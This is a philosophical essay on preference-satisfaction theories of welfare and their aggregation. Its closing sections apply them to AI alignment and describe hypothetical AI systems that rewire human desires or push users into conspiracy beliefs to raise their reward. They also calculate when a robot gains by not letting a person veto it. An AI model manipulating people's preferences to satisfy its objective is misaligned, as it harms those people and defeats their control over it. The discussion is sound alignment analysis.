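Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's arguments, that the account identifies a person with his current motives and so can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. A timid man, for example, may have an ideal of courage that conflicts with most of what moves him. Beaulieu proposes treating such ideals as part of the person's motives, so that the advisor takes them into account. This works for someone who already has the ideal, but it is less helpful for a man who is wondering whether courage is worth having, since the advisor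 can only tell him what someone with his present motives and ideals would want.

Loeb (1995) argues that no single theory can accommodate both of the intuitions that make full-information accounts attractive. One is that a person's good must be able to motivate that person. This requirement could limit the use of information. Letting information change a person more allows us to correct more mistakes, but it also gives us less reason to expect the actual person to care about the result.

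### Counting blades of grass

Even if we could solve all these problems, and everyone had one clear set of informed preferences, some people might still have preferences that seem bad for them. Rawls imagined an intelligent man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in parks and on well-kept lawns. Parfit adds that this man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, and would still rather count grass.

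More facts need not change the grass counter's mind. He can know exactly which problems he could solve and whom the solutions would help, that other people find counting grass dull, and that nobody will ever use his totals. Greaves and Lederman use his case to illustrate the kind of claim that "full information" must leave out, namely that such a life is objectively worthless.

Parfit's other example is a man whose strongest informed preference is for a life of causing other people as much pain as he can without being detected. Some people would stop if they vividly understood what their victims feel, but this man may already imagine their pain vividly, and that may be what he enjoys. Asking an ideal advisor doesn't obviously help either, because his advisor could share his tastes and want him to continue.

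Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must *always* remove such desires. He suspects that philosophers who expect this are unconsciously assuming that the process also removes desires for things it isn't good to get, which would make the process depend on facts about value.

Parfit considers it an inadequate defense to say that nobody is really like this, and that actual people who know the facts always prefer things we could accept as good for them. If we agree that the tormentor's life would be bad for him if he existed, we have agreed that an informed preference for a life doesn't make it good, even if every life that actual people prefer when informed is good for them. The defense might still be useful to someone who wanted only a reliable index of welfare, because an index can be reliable without explaining what welfare is. But it would depend on a large and doubtful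 claim about human psychology.

### Accepting the verdict or appealing to reason

Heathwood says we could accept that these people are no worse off for having unusual desires. We can still criticize their lives on moral or aesthetic grounds. It is fairly easy to accept that the grass-counter, as Rawls described him, is no worse off, because counting is the only thing that gives him pleasure. Rawls himself accepted that counting would be good for this man if nothing could change his nature. It is harder to accept that a man is no worse off if he might have enjoyed the mathematics too.

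It also matters why he counts. If he is merely disposed to count, with no enthusiasm, he is like Quinn's man with the radios, and on Heathwood's later theory the counting does him no good. The case is difficult only if counting genuinely attracts him, but then it starts to look like an eccentric hobby, and many people's hobbies would look pointless to anyone who didn't share them.

The verdict about the tormentor is less comfortable to accept, but we can condemn him morally without thinking he is badly off. Many people would be angry at how well his life was going, and their anger would make little sense if his cruelty automatically ruined it. Whether a moral calculation should give his preference any weight is a separate question, and Harsanyi thought it should not.

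The alternative is to add a requirement of reason. Sidgwick first describes a person's good as what he would desire with perfect foresight, but says that this description involves no judgment of value. He prefers to define it as what the person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence. According to Parfit, Sidgwick thought he needed the phrase about reason to exclude irrational desires, perhaps including the grass-counter's.

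In the passage, Sidgwick gives a somewhat different explanation. He calls the foresight definition "intelligible and admissible", but thinks common sense also treats a calm desire for one's own good as having authority over other impulses. If a man wants revenge and also wants what is best for him on the whole, the second desire has authority over the first even if it is weaker. A definition based only on the desires a person would have with perfect foresight leaves out this authority.

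Whether this excludes the grass-counter depends on what reason requires. Sidgwick regards equal concern for all the moments of one's conscious life as essential to rational conduct. The grass-counter can meet this requirement, since he may care equally about every year of his life and want to spend them all counting grass. The tormentor can meet it too. To exclude either man, we would have to say that some things are not worth wanting for their own sake, however consistently someone wants them.

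That would give the intuitive verdicts, but it would rely on more than facts about what people want or would want. We would also need to know which desires reason supports, and as Parfit notes, these might just be desires for the things on an objective list. Anyone building an index would then have to decide, before asking people anything, that mathematics is worth more than counting grass, which is the kind of decision that relying on preferences was supposed to make unnecessary.

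Parfit ends his appendix with a view on which welfare depends on both what a person wants and what is worth wanting. The best thing for someone might be to engage in worthwhile activities, such as gaining knowledge or loving other people, *while* strongly wanting to. On this view, there would be little or no value in knowledge that a person didn't want, or in pleasure taken in many other kinds of things. This would explain why giving Griffin caviar now does him no good, even if caviar is worth appreciating, and it could explain why the grass-counter gains little from a life he wants very much. The view would also require a list of what is worth wanting, which we couldn't get from anyone's preferences.

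## Harsanyi's utilitarianism and the preferences it leaves out

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argues that we should maximize the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. But he corrects some preferences before adding them up and excludes others, including those like the tormentor's.

### An equal chance of being anyone

A millionaire who favors capitalism because he is rich under it has only a personal preference, according to Harsanyi. To make a moral judgment, he would have to choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of occupying every position in either society. Suppose there are two societies with three positions each, and these utilities:

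| | Top | Middle | Bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Society B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Harsanyi thinks a rational person maximizes expected utility, and so would choose A. In a society of *n* people, the quantity to maximize is the average,

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / *n*.

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued for making the worst position as good as possible, a rule that favors B. Harsanyi considered this rule irrational.

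Harsanyi also derives the sum in another way. Suppose that each person and someone judging on behalf of society all have consistent preferences over gambles, and that the judge always favors an option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. He proved that the judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The weights are equal if the judge treats people equally.

Both arguments use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, and critics object that a willingness to gamble has no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that people's gambles show how much they care about the prizes. If a man pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, although the prize is only 200 times as large. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car. Harsanyi's inference is reasonable in this case, but two people can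 want something equally badly and differ in how much they dislike risk.

### A crowd that wants to see a beating

Harsanyi sums only informed preferences, formed with careful reasoning and a clear head. In his later paper, he also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a fashionable taste that someone only pretends to have. Because these corrections replace what someone seems to want with what he really wants, they are consistent with what Harsanyi calls preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person.

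But Harsanyi also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they are among a person's true preferences. Suppose 1,000 spectators each have a preference of strength 1 for watching a gang beat up a stranger, and the stranger has a preference of strength 600 against being beaten. The total is 400 in favor of the beating if we count every preference, but 600 against it if we exclude the spectators' sadism.

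Preference autonomy doesn't support this exclusion, because it implies that the beating is good for the spectators if they are well informed. Nor do Harsanyi's arguments for summing utilities support it. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people would almost certainly be a spectator, with a spectator's tastes, and could expect to gain about 0.4 from the beating. The condition about unopposed preferences has similar results even when there is no victim. Suppose an envious man hopes that the only copy of a rival's first novel has rotted in an attic, and nobody else, including the rival, cares. The condition then implies that it would be morally better if the novel had rotted.

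Harsanyi therefore needs a separate moral premise. He says our duties to others rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person could oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it. This is a good reason not to help the gang, but it is less convincing about the envious man, since goodwill toward him might include being glad that he got his harmless wish.

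Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view. Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who wrongly believes that other people are in torment and delights in it. Smart preferred this universe to one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary torments, because the deluded sadist is happy and can't harm anyone.

It is also unclear which hostile feelings to exclude. A woman who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same work may be responding to an injustice, and so may a pensioner who wants a swindler to suffer for robbing him. Harsanyi mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but he says that Nelson gave no clear criterion and leaves the problem for another occasion.

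Harsanyi might have been able to protect the stranger without excluding any preferences. He applies the utilitarian test to general rules rather than single acts, partly because people's expectations depend on what the rules permit. A rule that let any large enough crowd attack a stranger would frighten everyone, which would count heavily against it. But this protection depends on the size of the crowd, whereas excluding sadistic preferences protects the stranger from a crowd of any size.

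### Ann's three friends

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that even kind preferences about other people could distort the utilitarian sum. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about what other people get.

Suppose a town has one free studio to lend to an artist. Ben would gain 6 units from it and Ann would gain 5. Ann also has three friends who want her to have it, each with a preference of strength 1. If we count their preferences, Ann wins by 8 to 6. Ben would benefit more from the studio, but he loses because Ann is more popular.

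Dworkin called this double counting, since Ann's interest enters the sum through her own preference and again through her friends' preferences. He thought it violated the utilitarian principle of treating people as equals. The problem is more serious when people's preferences come from contempt. In one of his examples, some citizens want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient, although a black patient needs it more.

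H. L. A. Hart replied that the sum counts each preference only once. Ann's friends are separate people, and if we ignore what they want, we give them less of a say than everyone else. This seems right if the sum is a kind of vote. But if it measures welfare, we need to know whether the friends would be better off if Ann got the studio. On Barrett's view, if they want it purely for her sake, they would not be better off. Someone who accepts his view can leave out the friends' three points without adding a moral rule about popularity.

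That doesn't always help Ben, because the friends may also enjoy seeing Ann succeed. In *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) distinguishes a "minding effect", the happiness people get from seeing others happy or helping them to be happy, from a "concerning effect", concern for others apart from that happiness. He would include the first in social decisions and exclude the second as multiple counting. If each friend would get one point of real pleasure from Ann's success, she still wins by 8 to 6, so popular people can have an advantage even without double counting.

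### Leaving out malice or leaving out all external preferences

Harsanyi later adopted Dworkin's distinction and excluded all external preferences, including friendly ones. This rules out much more than malicious preferences.

Suppose Ann has no friends, but Ben has three enemies who want Ann to have the studio, each with strength 1, so that Ben won't get it. In an example from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them, but twice as strongly. Finally, suppose ten people want a remote forest left standing, each with strength 1, though none will ever visit it, and a logger would gain 4 by cutting it down.

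| | Count everything | Leave out malice | Leave out all external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has three friends | Ann, 8 to 6 | Ann, 8 to 6 | Ben, 6 to 5 |
| Ben has three enemies | Ann, 8 to 6 | Ben, 6 to 5 | Ben, 6 to 5 |
| Dorothy opposes domino towers | No towers, 2 to 1 | No towers, 2 to 1 | Chris builds |
| Ten people care about the forest | It stands, 10 to 4 | It stands, 10 to 4 | The logger cuts it down |

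Ann's friends and Ben's enemies want the same outcome equally strongly. If we exclude only malicious preferences, we have to find out why each group wants it, and the enemies have good reason to pretend to be Ann's friends. The wider exclusion avoids this problem. It also stops Dorothy from running Chris's life just because she feels strongly about how he lives. And it means that maximizing the sum doesn't require more of devoted people like Miriam, which was one of Sobel's worries about altruists.

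The main drawback of the wider exclusion is that it ignores much of what people care about most. Respondents to Benjamin and colleagues' survey put great weight on their families' happiness. If a father wants above all for his injured daughter to walk again, it still counts her wish to walk but gives no weight to his. This is fair to a child with no parents who needs the same treatment. But in the forest case, nobody has a personal interest in keeping the trees, so the logger's interest prevails however many people care about them.

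The two kinds of preference can also be hard to tell apart, as Dworkin acknowledged. A woman who wants to teach her nephew to swim wants him to be safe and also wants to be the one who teaches him. Someone who excludes external preferences would have to decide how much of her wish is for herself.

### Hare and Singer

Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, takes the opposite approach and gives equal weight to everyone's prudent desires. He asks what we could prescribe for everyone in a given situation, knowing that we might be the victim. As he describes it, this method makes no exception for malicious desires, so we would have to count the spectators' wish to see the beating.

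Hare deals with such cases by separating two levels of thinking. Usually, people should follow simple principles, such as not hurting others, without calculating. They should use utilitarian calculation to choose the principles that work best in the situations they are likely to face. A crowd whose pleasure outweighs its victim's pain is so unusual that a good upbringing needn't prepare anyone for it, and a good person would refuse to take part. However, if the case did arise as described, Hare's theory implies that the beating would be right, and he accepts that in some unusual cases only a bad person would do the right thing. Harsanyi avoids this result by excluding the crowd's preference for hurting the victim.

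Hare also thinks that breaking a promise to a dying man harms the man's interests, even though he will never know. This fits poorly with the now-for-now rule that Hare defended later, which excludes wishes about what happens after one's death. Hare tells readers who disagree about the dying man's interests to "forget about interests" and ask directly what they would prescribe. This makes his utilitarianism less dependent on a theory of welfare. Someone could agree with Parfit that the stranger's recovery does Parfit no good and still give moral weight to Parfit's wish for it.

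Peter Singer, who studied under Hare, defended preference utilitarianism in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He argued that thinking ethically means giving other people's interests the same weight as one's own. If people's interests are whatever they desire, this naturally leads to satisfying as many desires as possible, weighted by strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay similarly appeals to the Golden Rule, arguing that people want others to respect their preferences, not always to make them happier. Singer's version also gave him a direct reason why killing someone who wants to go on living is wrong.

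By 2014, when he published *The Point of View of the Universe* with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer had become a hedonist. He had also given up Hare's view that moral judgments are prescriptions, and had come to believe in objective moral truths that we can discover by reasoning. This weakened his case for preferences, since what people want is a natural starting point if ethics consists in making our prescriptions universal. If there are objective truths about what is good, we can ask whether getting what one wants is good in itself. Singer came to think that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves.

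### From preference to happiness

Ng reaches the same conclusion by extending Harsanyi's corrections. Harsanyi discounts spurious preferences and those that rest on ignorance. Ng thinks we should also discount informed preferences that come from irrational tendencies, such as caring too little about one's future welfare or pursuing biological fitness at the expense of welfare. He also excludes pure concern for others, to avoid multiple counting. He argues that only happiness is left after all these corrections.

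This works only if ignorance, irrationality and concern for others are the only reasons people ever prefer something to their own happiness. Harsanyi's later paper contains an apparent counterexample, taken from Griffin. During his painful last illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. He knew what he was choosing, and he need not have chosen it for anyone else's sake. Ng could call the choice irrational, but he would need a reason to think clear thought is not worth the pain. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), Ng says he regards happiness as the only thing of intrinsic value. Someone who doesn't already agree can accept Harsanyi's corrections without accepting Ng's further ones.

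Harsanyi's objections to hedonism don't refute Ng either. Harsanyi argues that hedonism can't explain genuine altruism, because it implies that parents make sacrifices for their children in order to be happy themselves. That objection is about why people act, so Ng can agree that parents act for their children's sake and still hold that the parents' own welfare consists in being happy.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson disagreed with economists who have equated preference with choice and welfare with preference. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), they argued that preferences are at best evidence of welfare. Someone's preference is good evidence of what would benefit him if he is trying to benefit himself, knows the relevant facts and is a good judge of his own interests. Their view revives Marshall's and Pigou's distinction between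 welfare and evidence of it. It also explains why a measure of welfare can leave out the preferences of Ann's friends without a special rule to exclude them. Her friends are thinking about what would be good for Ann, so their preferences are weak evidence of what would be good for themselves.

But we can't check evidence without some idea of what it is evidence of. Hausman and McPherson thought that economists could rely on ordinary beliefs about what makes people better off, without first settling on a theory. *Individual preferences and social justice* goes further and argues that we need a basis for comparing people's welfare that doesn't depend on their preferences. It claims that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights assumes such a basis by including economic and social rights. This is not decisive, because one could also defend a right to education by saying that nearly everyone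 would want an education if they knew what it was like.

### Being Ann and being Ben

We gave Ben 6 points and Ann 5, as if one scale measured them both. But as with Ana and Ruth, we can't tell from their separate preferences who would gain more.

Harsanyi points out that people compare one another's welfare all the time. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, someone has to decide who needs it most. He thinks we do this by imagining ourselves in each person's place, with that person's tastes, upbringing and character. A person who hates seafood shouldn't judge a fish lover's dinner by his own disgust.

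This method assumes that once we have allowed for such differences, people react to things in much the same way. Harsanyi admits that nobody can test this assumption, since we can't observe other people's feelings directly. But he argues that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all. His argument seems too quick, because we can believe that Ann enjoys her dinner without believing that, once we allow for their differences, she enjoys it about as much as Ben does.

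Comparisons of this kind can take the form of extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. Someone might prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, for example. Gambles can then show who gains more. Suppose we ask Clara, who knows both artists well, to choose between these:

- a 50 percent chance of being Ann with the studio, and a 50 percent chance of being Ben without it;
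- a 50 percent chance of being Ann without the studio, and a 50 percent chance of being Ben with it.

If she prefers the second gamble, then

u(Ben with) − u(Ben without) > u(Ann with) − u(Ann without).

By her preferences, the studio would benefit Ben more. This is Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone, applied to two people.

Greaves and Lederman defend the view that Clara can have such preferences even though she could not possibly be Ann. They draw a comparison with a story from the philosopher John Perry, in which he knows that someone in a supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realize that he is the one doing it. He has yet to learn something about himself that is more than a fact about a man called John Perry. Greaves and Lederman think that preferences can be about oneself in the same way, and that people can prefer things they know won't happen.

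Adler (2014) raises another problem in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. Clara's extended preferences may have nothing to do with welfare. She might prefer being a poor honest man to being a rich thief because she disapproves of theft, and this would not show that the honest man is better off. We would have to exclude some of her preferences before using the rest, as we had to with people's ordinary preferences.

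### When extended preferences differ

Harsanyi thought that well-informed people would all have the same extended preferences. If one person would rather be an adventurer and another would rather live quietly, something must have caused the difference, and he expected the difference to disappear once the description of each life included those causes. Broome replied that it could remain. In his example, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values a high income. Even when the description of each life includes the values and upbringing that go with it, Olga would rather be an academic and Neil would rather be a banker, because their own values still affect what they prefer.

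If Broome is right, we need a way to combine different people's extended preferences. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) start with the rule that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's informed preferences agree that it is. Under this rule, a single person who would rather be an average Roman slave than Queen Victoria would stop us from saying that Victoria was better off. In any sizeable country, someone will disagree about almost every pair of lives, so we could compare hardly any.

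They then prove that many other rules have the same defect. Suppose a rule meets these conditions:

1. If everyone prefers being one person to being another, the first is better off.
2. If A is better off than B, and B is better off than C, then A is better off than C.
3. The rule doesn't favor anyone arbitrarily.
4. The comparison between two lives depends only on how people rank those two.

If people's preferences can vary enough, any such rule gives every person a veto. Whenever someone prefers one life to another, the rule can't rank the second life above the first. Greaves and Lederman call such rules "spineless". The result is related to Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't require the rule to rank every pair of lives.

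Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the fourth condition, but they still need a suitable rule. If we awarded points by position, as Helen did with her three jobs, it would be unclear why we needed extended preferences, since we could award points to each person's ordinary preferences instead. They find it more promising to choose the overall ranking that disagrees with people's own rankings on the fewest pairs of lives. Victoria would then probably rank above the slave even if a few people would rather be the slave. But this method ignores how strongly people prefer one life to another. They suggest looking for a version that takes strength into account, but they don't have one.

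They also think that extended preferences face a deeper difficulty, which we can illustrate with Olga and Neil. Suppose they agree that Olga would be more successful than Neil as a banker, and that Neil would be more successful than Olga as an academic. Olga nevertheless prefers to be an academic, and Neil prefers to be a banker. If people's own preferences determine which life is better for them, and unanimous preferences determine who is better off, we get:

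- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both would rather be him.

It follows that Olga as an academic is better off than herself. Yet neither Olga nor Neil has inconsistent preferences. Olga prefers either academic life to either banking life, and Neil has the opposite preference.

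We could avoid the circle by requiring informed people to accept each person's own ranking of the lives that person could lead. Olga would then have to agree that if she were Neil, it would be better to be a banker. But she may have so little regard for a banker's values that she would rather be an academic even if she were Neil. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why more information must change her mind.

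Assuming that fully informed people know which lives are better and never prefer the worse one leads to one of two problems. If informed people can still disagree, the lives they disagree about can't be ranked, so we can again compare hardly any. If they can't disagree, their preferences have to match the facts about who is better off, but those facts are supposed to depend on people's preferences.

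Ng compares people's welfare using the smallest improvement a person can notice as his unit, so he doesn't need extended preferences. Someone may prefer 2 spoons of sugar in his coffee to 1.5, but he can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. Ng assumes that society is better off if half the population is noticeably better off and nobody else is noticeably worse off. He infers that if half the population gains an amount just too small to notice, and the other half loses such an amount, society is neither better nor worse off.

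Suppose there are four people, and we make two changes of this kind:

| | Ann | Ben | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change makes society better or worse off, so Ann's gain of two units must balance Dan's loss of two. The same reasoning applies to any two people, so we should add up everyone's units with equal weight.

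On this method, people who notice finer differences can count for more. If Ann can distinguish ten levels of comfort between a hard chair and a soft one, and Dan can distinguish only two, the soft chair is worth five times as much to her as to him, even if he would pay just as much for it. The unit also suits Ng's hedonism better than a preference theory. A man who wants his wife to be faithful may never notice any difference if she isn't, so Ng's unit can't measure how much her fidelity is worth to him.

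## A machine told to satisfy human desires

Harsanyi and Hare wrote for people, who have limited power to act on a theory and tend to stop when its results look monstrous. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm ask what would happen if a machine with neither limit tried to maximize the satisfaction of human desires. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

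Muehlhauser and Helm compare the machine to a genie that will enforce whatever moral principles you give it, exactly and forever, throughout the universe. If you tell it to maximize desire satisfaction, it could build a world that supplies everything people want now. But Muehlhauser and Helm think it could probably do better by rewiring people's brains so that they are completely satisfied "while lying quietly on the ground".

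Muehlhauser and Helm mean satisfaction in the technical sense, so these people want to lie on the ground and actually are lying there. They would not be under any illusion, as people in Nozick's experience machine are.

Parfit's example of the addict is similar, since it involves creating a desire that is easy to satisfy and then satisfying it. But the remedies for that case don't work here, because a machine that can rewrite desires could make lying on the ground genuinely attractive to people, as Heathwood requires, and could also rewrite their global preferences.

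### What the conclusion depends on

Muehlhauser and Helm blame the genie's great power and its literal reading of instructions. They also assume, without listing it as a cause, that the goal contains no penalty for changing what people want.

A machine has an incentive to change a desire whenever that is easier than satisfying it, even if the machine lacks the enormous power needed to rewire everyone. A weak program that can make a man slightly fonder of cheap films, but can't make good ones, has this incentive on a small scale. More power could remove the incentive, because a machine that could give people everything they now want would have no need to change them. Muehlhauser and Helm offer two reasons to think that no amount of power would be enough. People's preferences are often incoherent, and nothing can fully satisfy preferences that run in a circle, as Helen's did. People also want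 things that only one of them can have, as with Ann and Ben's studio.

The machine could understand people well enough to predict that the plan would horrify them and still carry it out, because their horror affects its choice only if the goal gives weight to it. The machine has to be literal only in the sense that it pursues the goal as written.

Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion depends on the missing penalty. It follows only if the goal counts whatever desires people have at the time, including those the machine has given them. If the goal counted only the desires people have today, rewiring them would score very badly, because almost everyone now wants not to be rewired. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom they quote, warned against an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values".

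### Nadia before and after

Suppose Nadia wants to play the cello for a living, live near her sister and have a large garden. These wishes conflict, and she would get 4 out of 10 without the machine's help and only 6 with it. The machine could instead change her so that she wants only to lie on the ground.

| | The machine does nothing | It helps her get what she wants now | It changes what she wants |
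|---|---|---|---|
| By the desires she has now | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| By the desires she would have after the change | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The machine should help her and leave her desires alone if we judge by her original desires, but it should change them if we judge by the later ones. It should also change them if we judge each life by the desires she would have while living it, because 10 is more than 6. This last result is awkward because the same comparison gave the right answer about the two desserts and the marriage.

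One could say that marriage changes people as a side effect, whereas the machine changes Nadia to raise her score. That difference may explain why the machine wrongs her. But a preference theory would still imply that she is better off, because it measures what she gets, whatever the machine's purpose.

We could instead require that Nadia approve of the machine's action, compared with its doing nothing, by both her present desires and her altered ones. This rules out changing her desires, which takes her from 4 to 0 by her present ones. But it also rules out helping her, which takes her from 2 to 1 by the altered desires, because more concerts and gardening would leave less time for lying down. The requirement would therefore stop the machine from finding her a better orchestra because of desires that she doesn't have and that only the machine could give her.

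### Eight objectives for a machine that can change people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. In the usual mathematical model of machine learning by trial and error, a reward function scores each of the system's actions, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with a person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change θ. Over *H* steps the total is

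R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step *H*),

and the designer has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob currently rates this exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, three steps of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

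Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converting Bob pays off after a few steps |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converting Bob pays off in a single step |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | The system may entrench them, even if the person would have changed his mind |
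| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable and may still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
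| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. This is the rule that required Nadia's approval twice. It leaves Bob alone, but it may also prevent a system from doing anything useful.

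The initial-reward objective can still give a system reason to change people, even though changing them can't change the scores. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit's youthful ambition to write poetry. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if he became one he would come to hate it. A system that goes by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then rates each step at −10. It would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he was one when the designer recorded his preferences.

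Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help either. Suppose changing Nadia loses 50 points at first, but she then gets 10 points a day instead of 6. The gains exceed the loss on the thirteenth day, so a system that plans only a week ahead would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of models with two reward functions and a one-way change. If the average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. But short horizons can also cause harm. For example, a system that plans only a short way ahead has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a site more attention today but loses its users' trust later.

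Carroll and colleagues use these invented cases only to show that each objective can fail. They also assume that the system knows how people's preferences work, which no real system does. But this makes the result more worrying, because the objectives fail even with that knowledge.

We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are bad. A boy who is afraid of water might rate his first swimming lesson at −100 and every later one at +100. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable if the story is changed. Their model also can't directly represent a preference about being changed, such as the boy's wish to get over his fear or Nadia's wish not to be rewired. They suggest adding such preferences, which would let a system treat the two cases differently.

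### Sorting good changes from bad ones

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) extends the worry to groups. Less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system that serves many people might do better by making their preferences more alike. This is a milder version of Muehlhauser and Helm's point about conflicting desires. If Ben came to prefer gardening, Ann could have the studio and both would get what they want.

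*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that we need to know how a preference changed before deciding whether a system should follow it. A system might follow a judgment that someone has revised after more thought, and ignore some other changes. This seems right when the later preference is better considered. But people also change through drift or choice, or because an experience transforms them, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that in these cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. When Aneri joined the police, she came to value conformity rather than learning that it was valuable.

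Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people anyway. They propose limits on that influence. One requires that a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values not conflict too much with one another. Another requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with.

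The rewired Nadia passes both tests easily. She has only one desire, so her desires can't conflict, and she is delighted with how things turned out. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, and protecting Nadia depends mostly on this limit. Someone would have to set it low enough to rule out her rewiring but high enough to allow swimming lessons.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

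The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of Carroll's paper, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, since people can seldom state everything they care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behavior. Researchers model this as an "assistance game" between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that has to learn it.

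Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it has found a house next door to Nadia's sister. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to her loving the house, which would be worth 10, and 0.2 to her hating it, which would be worth −20. If it buys the house at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it first gives her the chance to say no, and she refuses only if she would hate the house, the expected value is

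0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

A robot that was certain she would love it would gain nothing by waiting.

This is a good answer to the problem of the literal genie, which had no reason to check whether it had the right goal. But it depends on Nadia knowing what she wants. If she were equally likely to accept or refuse the house whether she would love it or hate it, letting her decide would be worth only 2, half the expected value of 4 from going ahead, and the robot would do better not to ask.

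People may know less about their preferences than they suppose. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made, for example by praising the smile of a woman they had rejected in favor of a solemn one. Behavior is also ambiguous, as Jill's glass of water showed. A robot that watched her at dinner could easily conclude that she doesn't like wine.

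Making the robot uncertain about Nadia's preferences doesn't settle whether it may change them. If its objective is to satisfy the preferences she has now, it should leave them alone. If the objective includes whatever she comes to prefer, the robot has a further reason to rewire her, because her preferences would be very easy to predict if she wanted only to lie on the ground. Russell says that content-selection algorithms on social media learn to change people in much the same way, making their clicks more predictable. He lists two open problems for his approach: how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and how to avoid giving a machine reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

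### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend keeping desires as the target but using ideal ones, such as those in Brandt's and Railton's theories. They cite an earlier proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and that giving him box A would not really help him.

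Yudkowsky wants a powerful AI to work out humanity's volition in the same way, as what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act only where people's wishes under these conditions largely agree. A majority might not be enough, since a strong and settled wish of 10 percent of humanity could block a weak and confused wish of 60 percent.

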